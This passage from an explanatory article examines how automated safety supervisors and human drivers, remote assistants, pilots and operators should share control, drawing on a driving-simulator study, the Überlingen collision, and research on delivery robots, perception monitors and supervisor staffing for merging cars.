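Here x is the car's current state, and Q is the smallest margin the car would have if it applied command u now and then drove as safely as it could. The margin could therefore shrink by at most 30% per step. If the driver's command broke this limit, the filter searched for the nearest command that met it, much like the minimally deviating supervisors described earlier.

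Participants drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes with their group's help, if any, and five more without help. Each filter group had 29 people, and the group with no filter had 25. The researchers told everyone, including the group with no filter, that they might receive AI assistance in the middle session.

The smooth filter intervened for 30.3% of that session and the last-moment filter for 19.7%, but the smooth filter changed the drivers' commands by about 40% less on average. Drivers with the smooth filter felt significantly more in control than those with the last-moment filter, and not significantly more or less in control than those with no filter. They were also more satisfied than either of the other groups. Ratings of control fell among drivers with the last-moment filter once it was switched on.

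This result seems to conflict with the F-16's ground collision system, which waits as long as it safely can before intervening to avoid annoying pilots. The difference is probably due to how often the systems intervene. A pilot may never experience an automatic recovery, so a late and forceful one is acceptable. The automated supervisor overrode the racing drivers for about a fifth of the session, and at that rate abrupt overrides become a large part of how driving feels.

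Both filters kept failures low, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Compared with no help, the smooth filter significantly reduced departures from the track but not collisions with the other car. A crash in the simulator only meant restarting from a standstill, so people might react differently to being overridden when they could get hurt.

Oh and colleagues also looked for signs that drivers had come to depend on the filters. In the final session, average lap times increased in both groups that had lost their filter, while the group that never had one continued to improve. These differences were not significant either, but they fit psychologists' finding that physical guidance often helps people perform a movement without helping them learn it.

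### When an order to proceed conflicts with a predicted collision

Suppose a robotaxi stops behind a parked lorry and requests instructions from a remote assistant. The assistant orders it to pull out and pass. As the car begins to move, its automated supervisor detects a cyclist coming up alongside and predicts a collision.

The supervisor should prevail here because the assistant based the order on images that are now several seconds old, and waiting for the cyclist causes only a minor delay. If a collision is as bad as 10,000 such delays, the car should wait whenever the chance of a collision is above one in 10,000, so the supervisor could be right to refuse the order even if nearly all of its alarms are false.

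If the predicted collision is instead with a sheet of plastic hanging from the lorry, a car whose supervisor has an absolute veto could wait for hours, because the sheet will not move out of the way. The assistant needs some way to overrule the supervisor, but this power can be narrow. The car could show the assistant a fresh image of the object and creep forward only if the assistant confirms that it is safe to touch. At 1 metre per second the car can stop within about 30 centimetres, so a mistake by the assistant would probably do little harm.

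On a motorway, stopping for the same sheet of plastic is no longer the safe choice. The car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with another car following 30 metres behind, when its automated supervisor brakes at 6 m/s². If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes equally hard, the second car will hit the first at a closing speed of 9 metres per second. But if the first driver recognises the plastic, cancels the braking after one second and holds the car's new speed, the two cars stay at least 20 metres apart.

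That is a good reason to let drivers cancel automatic braking, for example by pressing the accelerator, but the same pedal would also cancel braking for a real stationary car. If harm is roughly proportional to the square of the impact speed, hitting a stationary car at 30 metres per second is about 11 times as bad as being hit from behind at 9 metres per second, so braking is the better choice if there is more than a one in 11 chance that the obstacle is real.

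A driver who can see that it is a plastic sheet knows the chance is much lower than that. But the pedal signal is the same when a driver looks up from a phone and hits the accelerator in surprise, without knowing this. To help separate the two cases, a car could accept the override only if its driver monitoring system had just recorded the driver looking at the road. However, the system in the Philadelphia crash mistook looking at a phone for looking through the windscreen.

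A rule that always gives priority to the human, or always to the automated supervisor, will sometimes cause a crash or leave a vehicle stranded. Designers can set the priority for particular kinds of conflict instead, and they need to do this in advance because there may be no time to decide during a conflict.

### The Überlingen collision

On July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were flying towards the same point over Überlingen in southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. The passenger jet, a Tupolev, was taking a group of schoolchildren to Spain. An air traffic controller in Zurich was handling two workstations alone, and maintenance had disabled part of the system that should have warned him of a conflict.

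Both aircraft carried the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and predicts how close they will come. If two aircraft are on course to collide, their systems coordinate opposite manoeuvres, and each crew hears an instruction to climb or descend, which the pilots then carry out.

The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and told the DHL crew to descend. The controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions, repeated his order. The Tupolev's crew followed him and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided about half a minute after the TCAS instructions began, killing all 71 people on board.

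The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. The controller's plan depended on the DHL plane staying level, and the TCAS plan depended on the Tupolev climbing. German investigators found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the two crews could reasonably reach different conclusions about which instruction took priority.

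In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets flight procedures, made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it contradicts the controller, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. However, stall and ground-proximity warnings take priority over TCAS, and pilots may refuse a TCAS instruction that would endanger the aircraft.

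The rule suits this conflict well because TCAS has more recent information than the controller, has already coordinated with the other aircraft, and needs priority for less than a minute. A signal from another aircraft is also much stronger evidence that something is there than a dark shape in a camera image. A car's emergency braking system usually receives no signal from the obstacle and has not coordinated with the vehicle behind. The two 737 MAX crashes, in which software acting on one faulty sensor repeatedly worked against the pilots, are a reason not to give every automated system the same priority.

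### Giving each side the decisions it has time for

Making the person and the machine responsible for different decisions can prevent many conflicts between them. The machine can handle whatever may happen in the next few seconds, while the person decides less urgent questions, such as which side of a crowd to pass on or whether a path is open to the public.

*AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the work this way for delivery robots on pavements. The robot normally follows a rough route and avoids obstacles by itself. When it needs guidance, an operator can type an instruction such as "slow down", draw a path on the video image, or set an arrow for direction and speed. A neural network turns this into a detailed path, so the operator does not have to steer continuously. The operator can also take full control with a joystick.

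The researchers tested AURA on 16 real routes totalling about 2.8 km. People controlled the robot for 1.73% of the time, compared with 9.74% for the best of three other navigation systems. AURA also had fewer emergency interventions, with 17 per 100 metres compared with 43. However, AURA's two figures are hard to reconcile. At walking pace, a robot covers 100 metres in 72 seconds, and 1.73% of that is just over one second, too short for 17 separate interventions. The two measures may count human involvement differently.

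A second test used recorded video from 29 scenarios, and a program determined when a person would have needed to take over. It flagged a takeover if more than 10% of the robot's planned path overlapped an obstacle or other impassable area. A vision-language model also compared the plan with the path a human operator had driven, and flagged a takeover if the robot was going the wrong way.

Assuming each takeover lasted two seconds, people would have controlled the robot for 22.4% of the time it was following deliberately inaccurate route points. Written instructions reduced this to 12.5%, and drawn paths to 7.7%. But the instructions came from the path the human operator had driven, so they were reliable. A real operator would need time to type or draw instructions, and some of them would be wrong.

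In its present form, the judging program could not supervise a robot on a new street, because it needs a human path for comparison. Ma and colleagues have made it easier for a person to help a robot, but someone or something still has to notice that the robot needs help.

### Letting the machine ask for help

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated vehicle that tries to detect such moments itself. Two monitors check whether the vehicle's perception of its surroundings is reliable, and the vehicle can respond in several ways before it calls a person.

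The first monitor compares the objects detected by several different AI models. If one model's results differ too much from the others, the vehicle ignores them and combines the remaining results. The second monitor looks for objects unlike those in the training data. If it finds one, the vehicle switches to simpler software that groups laser measurements into shapes and classifies them by fixed rules, which treat rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. If this isn't enough, the vehicle can make an emergency stop.

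Problems that the vehicle cannot resolve go to a remote control centre. An operator there can change the driving mode, order a stop, drive the vehicle remotely or send someone to it. The vehicle regains control only after the operator confirms that the problem is over. The latched supervisors described earlier also require a separate condition to be met before they return control.

Aslam and colleagues tested both monitors on vehicles. Whether an operator can take over well after an alert is a separate question. It matters more in this design because the operator takes on responsibility for safety along with control, just when several layers of automation have failed to find an answer. It would be safer for the vehicle to reach a stable state first, so that the operator does not have to understand the scene while the vehicle is still moving.

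The monitors can also miss a problem. If every AI model makes the same mistake about a familiar kind of object, their outputs will match and the object will not look unusual, so no request will reach the control centre. The simpler software may also handle some real scenes poorly, because a woman pushing a bicycle, like the pedestrian in Tempe, fits neither a rectangle nor a cylinder very well.

### How many merging cars can one person supervise?

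When a vehicle asks for help, a supervisor must be free to respond. In *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) calculated what this would require for automated cars joining a motorway. If each merge took one minute of a supervisor's time, and each 18-minute trip included one merge, one person could in theory serve 18 cars. This assumes that the requests arrive one after another, without overlapping, and that the supervisor is busy every minute of the shift.

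Their design reduces the work by requesting a supervisor only when a collision is physically possible. The car calculates the farthest that it and each vehicle on the motorway could travel within a chosen time:

d = vt + ½at²

A vehicle with speed v and maximum acceleration a can travel up to vt + ½at² in t seconds, where t is the time a supervisor needs to take control, set at five to eight seconds. The merging car requests help if it and another vehicle could both reach the merge point within that time. For example, a car travelling at 25 m/s that can accelerate at 1 m/s² could cover about 138 metres in five seconds or 232 metres in eight. If it is 200 metres from the merge point and another vehicle could also get there in time, only the eight-second setting triggers a request. Allowing supervisors more time to take control therefore increases the number of requests they have to handle.

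A request cannot wait in a queue, because the danger is only seconds away. The share of requests that find every supervisor busy is:

P = (Aᵏ/k!) / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᵏ/k!)

Here k is the number of supervisors, and A is the average number who would be busy if someone answered every request. Suppose 3,000 automated cars merge each hour, 40% of them request help, and each request takes 30 seconds. That is 1,200 requests an hour, so A is 10. The table shows the share of requests that would get no supervisor, both in this case and if the cars needed help half as often.

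| Supervisors | Unanswered, 1,200 requests an hour | Unanswered, 600 requests an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 1.8% |
| 15 | 3.7% | 0.016% |
| 20 | 0.19% | 0.00003% |

Increasing the team from 15 to 20 supervisors makes unanswered requests about 20 times rarer. Halving the number of requests while keeping 15 supervisors makes unanswered requests more than 200 times rarer.

Automated cars already on the motorway can reduce the number of requests by cooperating. A car can share its planned path, which removes doubt about where it will be, and can also slow down to open a gap, which holds back the human drivers behind it. Hickert and colleagues calculate that, when 30% of vehicles are automated, cooperation raises the share of requests a team can cover from just over 90% to 99.9999%. With cooperation, the number of supervisors needed also tends to fall as more automated cars join the traffic,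 because each one can help others merge.

These results come from equations, with no human supervisors or real cars. They assume that requests arrive independently, so a sudden storm that made every merge harder would invalidate the calculation, as a power cut does for delivery robots. The design also needs people to take remote control at motorway speed within a few seconds, whereas Tesla limits its remote drivers to 10 mph.

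A car that receives no answer has at most eight seconds before a possible collision, so it needs a backup plan, such as slowing down on the slip road and waiting for a larger gap. If engineers can make that plan safe, the supervisor will mainly keep traffic moving, and a late answer will cause a delay instead of a crash.
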